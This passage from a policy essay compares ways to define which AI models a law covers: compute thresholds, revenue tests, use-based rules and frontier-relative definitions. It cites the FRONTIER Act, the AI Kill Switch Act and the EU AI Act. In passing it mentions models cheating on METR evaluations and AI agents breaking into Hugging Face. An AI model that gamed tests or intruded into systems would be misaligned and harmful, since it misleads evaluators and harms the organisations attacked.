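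The main argument against using test results to set the line is that they come late and depend on the tester. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon fell on both sides of 100 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If a law had applied to models above 100 hours, the developer and the regulator could both have cited METR to support opposing positions.

Compute could still be useful as a first filter. Lawmakers could set the line low enough to catch nearly every model that might matter, then exempt a developer if independent tests showed that its model fell well short of the dangerous abilities. The EU already has roughly this structure. Under this approach, a developer whose test results were inconclusive would still be covered, and the developer is in the best position to pay for better tests.

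### Following the money

Revenue and spending are even easier to check than compute, and a company can't fall below a revenue threshold by training more efficiently. Tests based on them also spare universities and start-ups. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have covered companies that train frontier models and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, takes this group to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

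There is a good case for regulating the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from a developer's security, hardware and decision-making as well as its models, and that a model can do harm without going on sale. OpenAI's unreleased research model, for example, did harm.

A company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The FRONTIER Act's tiers require both revenue and spending, so a research company that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not count as large, however capable its model. A small firm could also release a dangerous open-weight model while falling far below both thresholds.

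The AI Kill Switch Act uses financial thresholds that can exclude systems it is meant to cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2 an hour for each chip in the earlier example, the school's model would cost about $111 million to train, which is above the first threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same model would fall below it. The bill also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents that occur during structured testing. Both exclusions would apply to the Hugging Face breach that the bill's sponsors cite.

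### Regulating the use

Wang and colleagues think most rules should depend on how a model is used. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen job applicants, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the whole model can't reflect those differences, so it has to rely on technical properties such as compute, which they consider easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm. Under their approach, rules about fairness and appeals would apply to the grader, while the ghostwriting chatbot might not need any rules.

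Good Science Project made the argument more bluntly in 2024, comparing compute thresholds to policing wire fraud by how much electricity an office building uses. It also warned that dangerous models might need far less compute than 10²⁶ operations, which seems more plausible now than it did then.

Use-based rules work well when somebody openly uses a product for a known purpose. A school that buys grading software, for example, can check whether the software complies. But somebody planning an attack won't register that purpose, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no approved use that a regulator could have inspected. For those cases, a government needs some authority over the developer before the harm occurs, even if it follows Frazier in reserving new rules for novel threats.

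### Keeping up with the best models

A law could instead cover AI systems that perform close to the best available. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, the line moves as models improve, and an efficient model is covered once it performs well enough. Lawmakers would not have to set a threshold based on the number of computing operations, which would go out of date.

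However, a capability can still be dangerous after a year. A model released in the summer of 2027 with the hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview had in April 2026 would be more than a year behind and could fall outside the definition, but a hospital that hadn't replaced its software would be just as exposed to it.

The AI Act also has a version of this problem, because it defines systemic risk largely by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train could in principle rebut the presumption by showing that rival models had moved well ahead, even if its own model was no less dangerous than when the duties first applied.
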